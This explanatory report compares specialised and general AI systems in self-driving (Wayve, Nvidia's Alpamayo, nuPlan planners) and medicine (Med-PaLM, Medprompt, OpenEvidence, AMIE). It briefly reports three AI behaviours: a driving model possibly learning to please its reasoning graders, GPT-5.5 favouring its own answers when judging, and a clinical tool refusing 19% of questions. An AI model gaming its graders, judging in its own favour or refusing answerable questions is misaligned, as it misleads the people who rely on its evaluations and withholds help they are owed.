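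Wayve has trained a single network for the whole driving task since its founding. It sells software to carmakers rather than building cars, so its model has to work with different vehicles, chips and sensors, whereas Tesla's uses only cameras. Wayve's model drives without high-definition maps, the centimetre-scale surveys of lanes and kerbs that older systems need. Companies that need these maps must survey each new city and often write code for local quirks. Wayve says it has tested its system in hundreds of cities worldwide without that preparation, according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026).

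A successful test drive in a new city is evidence that the model generalises, but it is much weaker evidence of safety, because serious crashes are so rare that a test of a few hours or days would almost never include one. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick told Reuters that end-to-end systems should be quicker to develop and deploy, but he would not call either approach safer. Nissan plans to sell a van with Wayve's system in Japan by March 2028. Its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, considers the system the most advanced available but finds it hard to see how it makes decisions.

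Wayve's network may be less uniform than its marketing suggests. Understanding AI noticed a "safety expert sub-system" in a company diagram and found an earlier Wayve post about an emergency reflex that could use input from extra sensors. Claims Journal describes a safety map that the driving engine updates as traffic changes to show which paths the car can safely take. Wayve has published little about how these safety features work.

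On 3 September 2026 Wayve and Uber launched London's first robotaxi service, with a human supervisor behind the wheel of every car. They had authorisation for 15 vehicles, and neither company could give a date for driverless rides, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*. During a demonstration two days earlier, the operator had briefly taken over at a junction near Big Ben. The supervisors are there partly for legal reasons. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that Britain opened a permit route for driverless taxis in May, but Wayve's cars run under private hire licences, which require a human driver. Because every car has a supervisor, the service cannot yet produce a driverless crash rate to compare with Waymo's or Tesla's figures.

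### Alpamayo: a reason first, then a path

Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) starts from a complaint about end-to-end driving. Imitation works well in ordinary traffic but stays brittle in rare, dangerous situations, where examples are few and the right action depends on understanding why something is happening. Alpamayo-R1 is a vision-language-action model that tries to supply the missing understanding in words. Given camera images and the car's recent motion, o, it first generates a short piece of reasoning, R, and then a path, τ:

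P(R, τ | o) = P(R | o) × P(τ | o, R).

The second factor matters most because it makes the path depend on the reasoning as well as the images. A sentence such as "slow down because a cyclist is merging from the right" can therefore change where the car goes.

The central component is Cosmos-Reason, a VLM that Nvidia trained further on 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video to teach it how physical objects behave. Only 24,700 of those samples concern driving. Nvidia then added training data from driving, robotics, healthcare, logistics and other fields, including 100,000 driving samples that mark the important objects in a scene and give reasons for the next action.

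A general VLM is poorly suited to a car in two respects, and Nvidia built a specialised part for each. The first is the volume of images. A single 448-by-280-pixel image becomes 160 tokens, and at higher resolutions a car with six to ten cameras would produce thousands of tokens at every step. Alpamayo-R1 can use an encoder that merges all the camera images into one three-dimensional representation of 288 tokens, regardless of the number of cameras. With seven cameras, that is about 41 tokens per image.

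The second is the path. EMMA writes its coordinates as text, one digit after another, which is slow and does nothing to rule out movements that a car cannot make. Alpamayo-R1 instead predicts 64 pairs of numbers, one for each tenth of a second: an acceleration a and a curvature κ, which measures how sharply the car is turning. Simple equations of motion then give the speed v, heading θ and position x at each step of length Δt:

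vᵢ₊₁ = vᵢ + aᵢΔt

θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ + κᵢvᵢΔt + ½κᵢaᵢΔt²

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + ½Δt(vᵢ cos θᵢ + vᵢ₊₁ cos θᵢ₊₁)

The sideways position uses sines in place of cosines. Nvidia found that training on raw positions made the model sensitive to sensor noise, and that this form gave better driving in closed-loop tests. A separate decoder generates the numbers by refining random noise into a smooth path that fits the reasoning. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, so the model can produce about ten paths a second, compared with three for the fastest version of EMMA.

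Most of the work on Alpamayo-R1 went into the examples of reasoning. Earlier datasets contained advice too vague to drive by ("be cautious"), irrelevant causes such as sunny weather, and explanations that relied on events later in the video, which the car could not have known about. For Alpamayo-R1, annotators or an automatic labeller find the moment of decision in a clip and list only the causes visible before it. They then choose at most one of seven decisions about speed and at most one of eight about steering. The written explanation has to connect those causes to those decisions. After training the model on these examples, Nvidia used reinforcement learning to reward good reasoning, good paths and agreement between the two.

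Compared with a baseline that produced only a path, Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases. In closed-loop simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters with other road users. These are all relative changes. Alpamayo-R1 was also trained on labels explaining which objects mattered, which the path-only model never received, so part of the gain could come from that extra information rather than from the reasoning itself.

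Reinforcement learning raised the quality of the reasoning by 45% and its agreement with the car's actions by 37%. The first figure deserves some caution. A large reasoning model did the grading, and feedback from a large reasoning model had also guided the training, so the system may have learned to produce reasoning that such graders score highly. The improved agreement reduces a problem that Hwang and colleagues acknowledged in EMMA, whose stated reasons need not match its path, but mismatches can still occur.

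### From 34 billion parameters to two

Alpamayo-R1 came in sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and driving improved consistently with size. In August 2026 Nvidia announced Alpamayo 2 Super, with 34 billion. At an industry summit in September, Nvidia product director Matt Cragun explained how the company plans to fit the model into a car, according to 日経ビジネス電子版's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート*. Customers' cars will run a student model of about 2 billion parameters, which Nvidia distils from the original and quantises, storing its weights with fewer bits.

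The student will also run alongside a conventional driving system, called a classical stack. The classical stack and the reasoning model each propose a path, and an arbitration layer evaluates both in real time and picks one. Unlike Waymo's validation layer, which can block a path from the Driver, this arrangement always gives the car an alternative from an independent system. But the arbiter has to pick the better path when the two systems disagree, which will often be in the unusual situations the reasoning model is there to handle. If the arbiter judges by conventional rules, it could reject the reasoning model's path even when that model has interpreted the scene correctly.

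Nvidia's published gains are for Alpamayo-R1, not for the 2-billion-parameter student or the combined system. Customers' experience with Alpamayo on the road is also at an early stage. CNA reported in October that the Swedish trucking company Einride will first run Alpamayo in "shadow mode", in which the model makes decisions alongside the existing software without controlling the truck, and that it plans a live road evaluation for the second half of 2027.

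At the same summit, Yuji Fujita, a partner at PwC Consulting, said that hybrids of this kind had become mainstream in development. In these systems, rules enforce safety limits and an end-to-end model judges the situation. If he is right, learned models have taken over the central driving decisions at most companies, while handwritten rules remain as a check.

### Does knowledge from text and web images improve driving?

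A clean test of the value of pretraining is to train two copies of a network on the same driving data, one starting from a pretrained vision-language model's weights and the other from random weights. Hwang and colleagues did this with EMMA and found that starting from Gemini's weights reduced average error on nuScenes by about 14%.

That result favours pretraining, but it comes from an open-loop test that a network without camera input can do well on. The dataset also has less than six hours of driving, and pretraining usually helps most when data for the task are scarce. A company with millions of hours of recordings might gain much less on ordinary roads, but pretraining might still help in situations that are rare even in a collection that large.

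Alpamayo-R1's results do not establish the value of Cosmos-Reason's earlier training. The comparison with a path-only baseline measures only the value of reasoning and of the labels used to teach it. The improvement from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters could reflect better general knowledge or simply a larger network.

General knowledge from text and web images can also influence a car that has no language model on board, because a VLM can help train its driving system. Nvidia had a general VLM, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, label part of its driving data. *Alpamayo-R1* cites two other research systems that use a VLM only in training: VLM-AD uses one to supervise a driving model, and DiMA distils one into a planner that contains no language model.

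Some large developers have decided against using language in the driving loop. Jin Yuzhi, who runs Huawei's car business, said in 2025 that the company would not follow the vision-language-action route, which he considered a shortcut. He preferred a "world action" model that goes from sensor data to control without passing through language. Momenta, a Chinese supplier that works with 26 carmakers, pretrains its R7 model on large amounts of real driving so that it learns physical common sense and cause and effect, its vice-president Lao Shihong told the summit in Japan. The Israeli supplier Mobileye takes a middle position. In January 2026 it described a vision-language model that advises the planner about unusual scenes but does not produce the path, much like the "hints" in Waymo's system.

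Driving models can score well in simulation without language. Bench2Drive scores closed-loop driving on short simulated routes out of 100. SimLingo, which Renz and colleagues built on a VLM, set the best result in early 2025 with about 85. In December 2025, Nguyen and colleagues reported 95 in *LEAD* with TransFuser v6, which has no language model. They mainly changed the demonstrations that the network learned from. The simulated expert had been able to see things that the network could not, such as cars hidden behind others, and they narrowed that gap. TransFuser v6 also uses lidar, whereas SimLingo uses only a camera, so the ten-point difference does not isolate the effect of using language. The results do show that better driving data can outweigh the advantage of a VLM, at least in this simulator.

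### The rules that beat the networks

As recently as 2023, it was unclear whether learning helped with planning at all. nuPlan, a benchmark based on more than a thousand hours of human driving in four cities, gives each planner a map and the positions of nearby objects, so it tests planning alone. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes an entry made almost entirely of rules. It follows the centre of the lane and sets its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from 2000 for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. At each step it combines five target speeds with three sideways offsets, simulates the 15 resulting paths four seconds ahead, scores them for collisions, progress and comfort, and takes the best.

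In closed-loop tests with traffic that reacted to the car, this rule-based planner scored 92 out of 100. The old formula alone scored 77, and the best purely learned planner in the comparison scored 72. The rule-based planner scored only 42 in the open-loop test because its driving differed slightly from the human's. A version that used a small network to adjust only the later part of the path corrected the low open-loop score and won that year's nuPlan competition.

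Learned planners have since caught up with rule-based ones. In 2024 Cheng and colleagues reported that PLUTO, trained by imitation, was the first learned planner to beat the rule-based one, although it used a rule-based check to choose among its paths. Jaeger and colleagues trained CaRL (2025) by reinforcement learning with a simple reward, mainly for progress along the route. It scored 90.6 with reactive traffic, just below the rule-based planner. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Apple researchers trained a policy by having it drive among copies of itself for 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, with no human driving to imitate. It beat the previous best results on nuPlan and two other benchmarks.

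None of these planners learned from text. They show that a system can learn ordinary driving skills, such as merging, yielding and keeping its distance, from driving experience alone, and that some of those skills can be written as a short set of rules. But nuPlan represents the world only as boxes and lanes, so a burning vehicle is the same as any other obstacle and a police officer's hand signal does not appear. Waymo and Nvidia expect general knowledge to help in such cases, and a fair test of it would have to include enough of them to affect the results.

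## Med-PaLM and its successors: medical tuning against general language models

Researchers can compare specialised and general systems more directly in medicine than in driving, because a medically tuned language model and a general one can answer the same written questions. For years the usual test was MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination. Its US test set has 1,273 questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. About 60% counts as a pass.

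### How Google tuned PaLM for medicine

Google announced Med-PaLM in December 2022. Its developers started with Flan-PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters that Google had trained to follow written instructions, and adapted it by instruction prompt tuning. They placed a short run of adjustable vectors (lists of numbers in the form the model uses internally for words) in front of each question. They then trained only those vectors, leaving the model's weights unchanged, to make its answers more like a set of examples. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that a panel of five clinicians prepared the examples.

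Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% on MedQA, and Med-PaLM, the same model with medical tuning, scored 67.2%. The tuning did not improve multiple-choice answers, but it did improve longer ones. Clinicians judged 92.6% of Med-PaLM's written answers to be in line with scientific consensus, compared with 61.9% of Flan-PaLM's.

Med-PaLM 2 followed in 2023. Google started from a stronger general model, PaLM 2, and this time trained all of its weights on medical questions and answers. It also used a prompting method called ensemble refinement, in which the model first wrote 11 lines of reasoning about a question. The model then read the question and all 11 attempts and wrote a new answer. It repeated this second step 33 times, and the most common answer became its final one. The method took 44 calls to the model per exam question. Med-PaLM 2's best MedQA score was 86.5%, but Google had changed the base model,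 the training and the prompting together, so the score does not measure the effect of the medical training alone.

### Medprompt: the same exam without medical tuning

Nori and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer at the time, tried to beat Med-PaLM 2 with GPT-4 and no fine-tuning. Their method, Medprompt, has three steps:

1. For each test question, a program finds the most similar questions in MedQA's separate training set and puts them in the prompt as worked examples. It measures similarity by turning each question into an embedding and looking for its nearest neighbours.
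2. Each worked example includes an explanation as well as an answer. Med-PaLM's developers had asked clinicians to write such explanations. For Medprompt, GPT-4 wrote them itself, and the program threw out any that led to a wrong answer.
3. The program asks each test question several times with the options in a different order and takes the most frequent answer. This reduces errors caused by a model's tendency to favour an option for its position in the list.

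GPT-4 with Medprompt scored just over 90% on MedQA, about nine points more than with simple prompts. It made 27% fewer errors than the best specialised model and needed roughly a tenth as many model calls. It also had the best results on the other eight datasets that Nori and colleagues tried. None of Medprompt's steps is specific to medicine, and the team also used them on exams in law, accounting and electrical engineering.

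The team set aside a fifth of the questions until the end, and GPT-4 did marginally better on those than on the rest. This rules out a prompt fitted too closely to the test, but GPT-4's pretraining data could still have included the questions. Medprompt also drew on thousands of medical exam questions as examples, so it still used specialist medical material, supplied in the prompt rather than through fine-tuning.

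Newer models have since surpassed these scores. In 2026 OpenEvidence, a US company that makes an AI reference tool for doctors, announced that its new Darwin model had correctly answered all 660 questions in its MedQA test. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* gives 99.7% for Claude Fable 5, 99.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 99.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which answered six fewer questions correctly than Darwin.

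Google sold versions of Med-PaLM 2 to healthcare companies as MedLM from December 2023 until it retired the service in 2025. Med-Gemini, a 2024 family of research models tuned from Gemini, reached 91.1% on MedQA using web search. MedGemma, released in 2025, is a set of small models with public weights that other developers can adapt. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, the journal paper on MedGemma, reports that larger general models often did better, but the most expensive of them cost 500 times as much to run as the smallest MedGemma. MedGemma's clearest advantage for its size was in reading medical images. It also lost little general ability in its medical training, scoring only slightly below the general Gemma 3 models of the same size on non-medical tests.

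### Medical models against their own base models

GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 differ in more than medical training, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* by comparing each medical model with the general model it came from. They tested seven medical language models and two medical vision-language models, all with public weights. The models' developers had continued pretraining an existing model, mostly on PubMed articles, guidelines and textbooks, so the two models in each pair had the same size and architecture.

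Models can be very sensitive to the wording of a prompt, and the best wording often differs between them. The team therefore chose each model's prompt separately, trying up to 110 combinations of format and worked examples on a validation set. They then resampled the test questions 10,000 times to estimate how large a difference chance could produce, and counted a win only when the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

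With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical language models beat their base models in 12.1% of comparisons, tied in 49.8% and lost in 38.2%. Only BioMistral-7B won more often than it lost both with and without examples, and its absolute scores were low. BioMedGPT-LM-7B did worse than its base model on 92.3% of the datasets. Neither medical vision-language model showed a consistent gain.

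The same data could have supported the opposite conclusion. When Jeong and colleagues repeated the comparison without worked examples, but chose the prompt to suit only the medical model and ignored statistical uncertainty, the medical models' win rate rose from 9.4% to 70.5%. Many earlier claims that medical models were better rested on comparisons with one or both of these flaws.

The most likely explanation is that general models have already trained on much of the same material. Public datasets used for general pretraining often include PubMed, so training on it again adds little. However, the study covered only models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and questions with fixed answers, and it did not test whether medical pretraining makes later fine-tuning more effective.

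The extended version, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), addressed that last gap. It covered ten medical language models, added questions about clinical notes and fine-tuned both models in each pair. It reached the same conclusion. On the questions about clinical notes, the medical models won 26.7% of comparisons and lost 56.7%.

Later benchmarks agree in part, but they compare medical models with unrelated general ones, so they cannot isolate the effect of tuning. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, MedGemma-27B often came second, but the other medical models did no better than several general ones. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to the 80.2% of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. MedGemma was among the best at classifying specific disorders, but on open-ended tasks such as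 writing a management plan, it scored 82% to 88%, while the best general models scored about 96%.

### Two clinical products against three general models

Most of the models that Jeong and colleagues tested were research releases. Doctors are more likely to use a commercial product such as OpenEvidence or UpToDate Expert AI. These products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of guidelines, journal articles or expert summaries and adds the relevant passages to the prompt before a language model writes the answer. OpenEvidence is free to verified US clinicians and carries advertising. An individual subscription to UpToDate Expert AI, from the publisher Wolters Kluwer, costs about $699 a year.

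Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, compared both products with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. During peer review the team, based mainly at the hospital system NYU Langone Health in New York, switched to newer general models and added a test with human raters. *Nature Medicine* published the final study on 12 June 2026. It had three parts:

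- 500 MedQA questions.
- 500 items from HealthBench, a set of health conversations developed by OpenAI. Physicians wrote a list of scoring criteria for each conversation, and AI models check answers against it.
- 100 anonymised questions that NYU clinicians had put to the hospital's private version of GPT during routine care. Twelve US physicians, who did not know which system had produced which answer, scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity.

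Three physicians rated each answer to the real questions. The team also included Google Search's AI summaries in this part, for a total of six systems and 1,800 ratings. The scores below come from Dennstädt's report *Medicine* for the German technology site heise.

| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
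| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general models came first in every part, but their margins varied widely. Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500 on MedQA, while the gap on HealthBench was at least 14 points. On the real questions, the clinical products did about as well as a free search feature.

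The journal's *Peer Review File* shows that OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity for the real questions, at 2.84. If the four scores carry equal weight, its other three average about 3.37, so presentation probably explains some of its deficit but not all of it. The file also shows that UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the questions, against 1% to 3% for the general models. If every refusal received the minimum score, UpToDate's average on the questions it answered could be as high as about 3.68, level with the general models. The systems did not differ significantly in how often they gave harmful or invented content.

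### The objections and the replies

OpenEvidence publicly attacked the study, and the argument soon spread well beyond the company. The journal's reviewers had already raised several of the same points.

One objection was that the general models may have trained on the questions and answers in MedQA and HealthBench, which are public. In *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026), OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, said his company had chosen not to train on them. The NYU team accepted that contamination was possible and said it had therefore added the hospital's private questions, which could not have been in any model's training data. OpenEvidence's own record weakens its complaint, since, as Kucharski points out in *Benchmark bickering*, the company had promoted a perfect score on the US licensing exam the year before.

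Another weakness of HealthBench is that AI models do the scoring. In the first version of the study, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the only grader on OpenAI's benchmark, and an OpenAI model came first. The team replaced it with a majority vote among GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same three general models it was testing. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of UpToDate's owner, told Palmer that such graders "tend to reward family resemblance". A reviewer argued that the human ratings should be the main evidence, and the team agreed to treat HealthBench as supplementary.

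The case against the clinical products therefore rests mostly on 12 doctors' ratings of answers to 100 questions. Ratings of the same answer agreed only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10 to 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement), although 89% to 95% were within one point of each other. The overall order was far more stable, and all 12 doctors ranked the general models above the clinical products. They may still have preferred the general models for their style. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT told Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, that an overall ranking favours general models because they are more fluent and conversational. The doctors did score correctness and safety separately from clarity, but a smooth answer may also seem more correct. Ghassemi still considered this part of the study among its most compelling.

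The team also tested the general models and the clinical products under different conditions. It reached the general models through programming interfaces (APIs) with web search switched on, but had to type every question into the clinical products by hand in a browser because they offered no public API. Hidden instructions or length limits on a website can change the answers, though the team replied that doctors use the products in exactly this form. The clinical products' answers to the two public benchmarks dated from September to November 2025, while the general models' dated from February 2026. For the real questions, the team queried all the systems in February.

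OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest. It said that the researchers had asked for access to its API to build a competing product, and that after it refused, "this paper coincidentally appeared". It asked *Nature Medicine* for a retraction and a public apology. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the journal and the hospital required. The blind ratings would limit the effect of any conflict of interest on the scores, but it could still have affected the choice of questions. Outsiders cannot check that choice because the team published its scoring guide but only some sample questions.

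### The rival study and OpenEvidence's part in it

Three days after the *Nature Medicine* paper appeared, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison, according to Palmer. The group posted a preprint less than two weeks later. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence and compared its answers with those of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. In the study, 149 doctors saw pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, without the systems' names, and chose the better answer on each of five measures.

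The main result is a win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

A system that always wins scores 100%, and one that wins as often as it loses scores zero. OpenEvidence scored 24.7% on accuracy (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 30.8) and 38.8% on the quality of its sources. Claude and Gemini scored close to zero on accuracy, and GPT-5.5 scored −21.1%. Doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and GPT-5.5's answers were usually shorter. But OpenEvidence still scored above zero when its answer was the shorter one.

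OpenEvidence supplied the questions, helped to plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the doctors. None of the researchers has a connection with the company. They fixed the statistical plan in advance, and Feng and colleagues analysed the results without knowing which system was which. These precautions guard against bias in the analysis more than bias in the sample. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors OpenEvidence emailed completed the survey, and about half of those who did had OpenEvidence accounts. Doctors without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy, by 22.6%, so loyalty among existing users cannot fully explain the preference.

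Each of the two studies took its questions from users of one of the systems being tested. The NYU clinicians had written theirs for a version of GPT, and Oermann told Palmer that they were short, while the OpenEvidence questions were far longer. A product that has developed around its users' habits should do well on their questions.

The source of the questions can't explain everything, though, because Feng and colleagues also used 187 questions from HealthBench. Doctors preferred OpenEvidence on those too, by 14.1% on accuracy, whereas the AI graders in the NYU study had put it far behind on the same benchmark. The two studies used different samples and product versions, and they also judged answers differently. Doctors compared two answers directly in Feng and colleagues' study, while AI models checked answers against a list in the NYU study. Feng and colleagues also had the three general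 models repeat the doctors' task. The AI judges usually agreed with the doctors about the best system but disagreed about the rest, and GPT-5.5 markedly favored its own answers. This supports the concern about AI graders on HealthBench.

### A test of harm

A third study, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), comes from researchers who were not responding to either side. They built a benchmark from 100 written requests for advice that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, with ten altered versions of each. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do, so a system could lose marks for leaving out an important action as well as for recommending a dangerous one.

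The researchers updated the study in July 2026 with results for four clinical products, from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health, which had agreed to provide API access. Palmer reports that 2.9% to 5.4% of the clinical products' answers contained an error that could cause severe harm, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The differences among the four clinical products were not statistically significant.

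This is stronger evidence for the clinical products than OpenEvidence's survey. The researchers kept part of the test set private, and scores on the private and public cases were very similar. Gemini models also did the grading, so any bias towards familiar styles should have helped the general models. The automatic grader agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other.

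Wu and colleagues also entered some of the cases by hand, as the NYU team had done. Every product tested both ways scored lower by hand than through its API. The manual tests took place slightly earlier, so newer versions may account for some of the difference, but the result suggests that the NYU study could have understated what the clinical products can do. Doctors who use the website, however, would get the kind of answers seen in the manual tests.

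NOHARM rewards complete plans, so it can count a brief answer as a harmful omission even when a specialist would find it sufficient. Its scores therefore measure something narrower than overall quality. When the researchers added a prompt asking for completeness, the general models improved and the clinical products got worse. The researchers think the clinical products already contain carefully written instructions of this kind. The clinical products stayed ahead as a group with either prompt, but users of general models can evidently get some of the same advantage by writing a better prompt.

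### Added layers on a language model

One of *Nature Medicine*'s reviewers pointed out that OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are themselves built on language models. The NYU study's first title could have suggested otherwise, so the team changed it. Both products cover every medical specialty and answer questions about diagnosis, treatment and drug safety. They have little in common with a task-specific system such as IDx-DR, which grades one disease from one kind of photograph.

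All three studies therefore compare a language model with a medical layer to one with a general layer. The medical layer includes selected sources, a search program, instructions and an interface, and perhaps fine-tuning. The companies don't disclose which base models they use or how they train them, so outsiders can't tell which part helps or hurts. The general layer included web search in both the NYU team's study and Feng and colleagues' study. Whether OpenEvidence wins or loses, the result would not show that narrow AI can replace general AI in this work or that specialisation is useless.

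The medical layer does have uses that a score for answer quality can miss. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) checked 4,979 references from OpenEvidence and confirmed none as invented, but did not test whether they supported the claims attached to them. In the survey by Feng and colleagues, OpenEvidence's lead on every measure grew when the doctors could see the citations, although they may also have recognised OpenEvidence from familiar citations.

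None of these studies followed patients, and Ghassemi told Spichak that there is too little evidence to claim that any of the systems improves patients' health. For now, some doctors use medical tools and general models for different tasks. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre in Boston and is a senior author of NOHARM, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but asks a general model for a second opinion on difficult cases.

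## AMIE, MIRA and MAI-DxO: general models as diagnosticians

A doctor making a diagnosis has to find the relevant facts by asking questions and ordering tests, whereas an exam question supplies them. Researchers have built programs to do this since the 1970s. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University, used several hundred hand-written rules to identify the bacteria behind serious infections and recommend antibiotics. Other early programs calculated probabilities for a single problem, such as acute abdominal pain. Later, symptom checkers on websites and phones used similar logic, asking users to pick symptoms from a list and answer a set series of questions. Semigran and colleagues tested 23 of these checkers in a 2015 *BMJ* study and found that they listed the correct diagnosis first in only 34% of evaluations.

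Google's AMIE, the German research system MIRA and Microsoft's MAI-DxO are all built on general language models and choose their own questions or tests as a case unfolds. They differ in how much medical training their developers gave the model and how much structure they added around it.

### How the first AMIE learned to interview patients

Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, built the first AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) on PaLM 2, the general model behind Med-PaLM 2. They fine-tuned it on medical exam questions, summaries of hospital notes and transcripts of about 89,000 real consultations. But real transcripts are full of interruptions and slang, and they leave out many diseases. The team therefore had AMIE produce more training conversations through self-play:

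1. A program searches the web for the typical patients, symptoms and treatment of a disease, and AMIE writes a fictional patient from the results.
2. Copies of AMIE play the patient, the doctor and a moderator that decides when the consultation is over.
3. Another copy acts as a critic. It has the correct diagnosis and gives the doctor copy feedback, and the doctor copy then repeats the consultation with the same patient. This happens twice.
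4. The team discards consultations that ended in a wrong diagnosis, fine-tunes AMIE on the rest and starts again with the new version.

Each round generated 11,686 conversations about 5,230 conditions. When talking to a patient, AMIE makes three model calls before each reply. The first summarises the case, lists possible diagnoses and notes missing information. The second drafts a reply, and the third checks the draft for errors, repetition and lack of empathy.

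The team compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians in Canada and India, using a medical school exam format in which actors play patients. In each of 159 scenarios, the actor held one text chat with AMIE and one with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians'. Specialist doctors rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

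AMIE's advantage came from interpreting answers rather than asking better questions. When Tu and colleagues gave AMIE the transcripts of the physicians' consultations, it diagnosed about as accurately as it did from its own consultations, and more accurately than the physicians. The communication ratings are less convincing, because doctors rarely hold consultations by live text chat and AMIE's longer replies may have made it seem more attentive. The study did not test PaLM 2 without the medical training, so it cannot show how much self-play contributed.

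### Three visits, and a newer model without the tuning

A later version, described in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, covers care after diagnosis. Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) replaced PaLM 2 with Gemini 1.5 Flash and split the work between two agents. A fine-tuned dialogue agent talks to the patient. A slower management agent searches clinical guidelines, drafts four treatment plans and merges them into one, with references to the guidelines.

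One study compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 scenarios, each with three text-chat visits. The physicians could consult the same guidelines as AMIE and had unlimited time to read them after each visit. Specialists judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95% of first visits, compared with 72% for the physicians. By the third visit, the figures were 98% and 81%. The largest gap was in how precisely the plans specified treatments, such as the drug, dose and duration. On the first visit, 96% of AMIE's plans were precise enough, compared with 62% of the physicians'.

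Raters checked plans partly for agreement with British guidelines, which favoured AMIE because the physicians worked in Canada and India. But the visits were only a day or two apart, which probably helped the physicians remember each case.

The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* contains the most direct evidence about what AMIE's medical tuning and added structure were worth. The team reran the 100 scenarios with a simulated patient and an AI grader, trying different models with and without the extra components. Four of the 25 criteria illustrate the pattern:

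| Visits rated favourably (%) | Gemini 1.5 Flash, simple prompt | AMIE as tested against physicians | Gemini 2.5 Flash, simple prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash with both AMIE agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable diagnosis | 87.7 | 91.7 | 96.0 | 95.3 |
| Appropriate management plan | 77.7 | 72.3 | 95.0 | 93.7 |
| Asking about family history | 64.3 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 96.7 |
| Comparing treatment options | 60.3 | 65.7 | 90.3 | 93.3 |

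The medical tuning and the agents greatly improved the older model's history-taking but made its management plans slightly worse. The newer model, with no medical tuning and only a simple prompt, beat the complete AMIE system on 24 of the 25 criteria. Adding AMIE's agents to the newer model changed little. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the tuning and multi-agent design may become unnecessary as general models improve.

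However, Gemini 2.5 Flash also played the patients and graded the conversations, so it may have favoured its own style. The test also left out guideline use, which the management agent was designed to improve.

A multiple-choice test on medicines avoids the problem of AI grading. On questions based on US drug labels, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 76.3%, AMIE 72.0% and the physicians 61.3%. GPT-5 was given the relevant labels, while AMIE had the harder task of finding them itself. Even so, GPT-5 was at least close to AMIE without AMIE's medical training.

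### AMIE with real patients

AMIE's developers had dropped its medical fine-tuning by the time they tested it with real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro with detailed prompts that took it through five phases, from introductions to a summary of possible diagnoses. Halfway through the study, the developers switched to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses had become too slow.

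Between April and November 2025, 100 adults completed a text chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. A physician watched each chat live and could stop it for safety reasons. The physicians never needed to do so, but they stepped in three times to clarify or correct something. Zero safety stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. The study excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health complaints.

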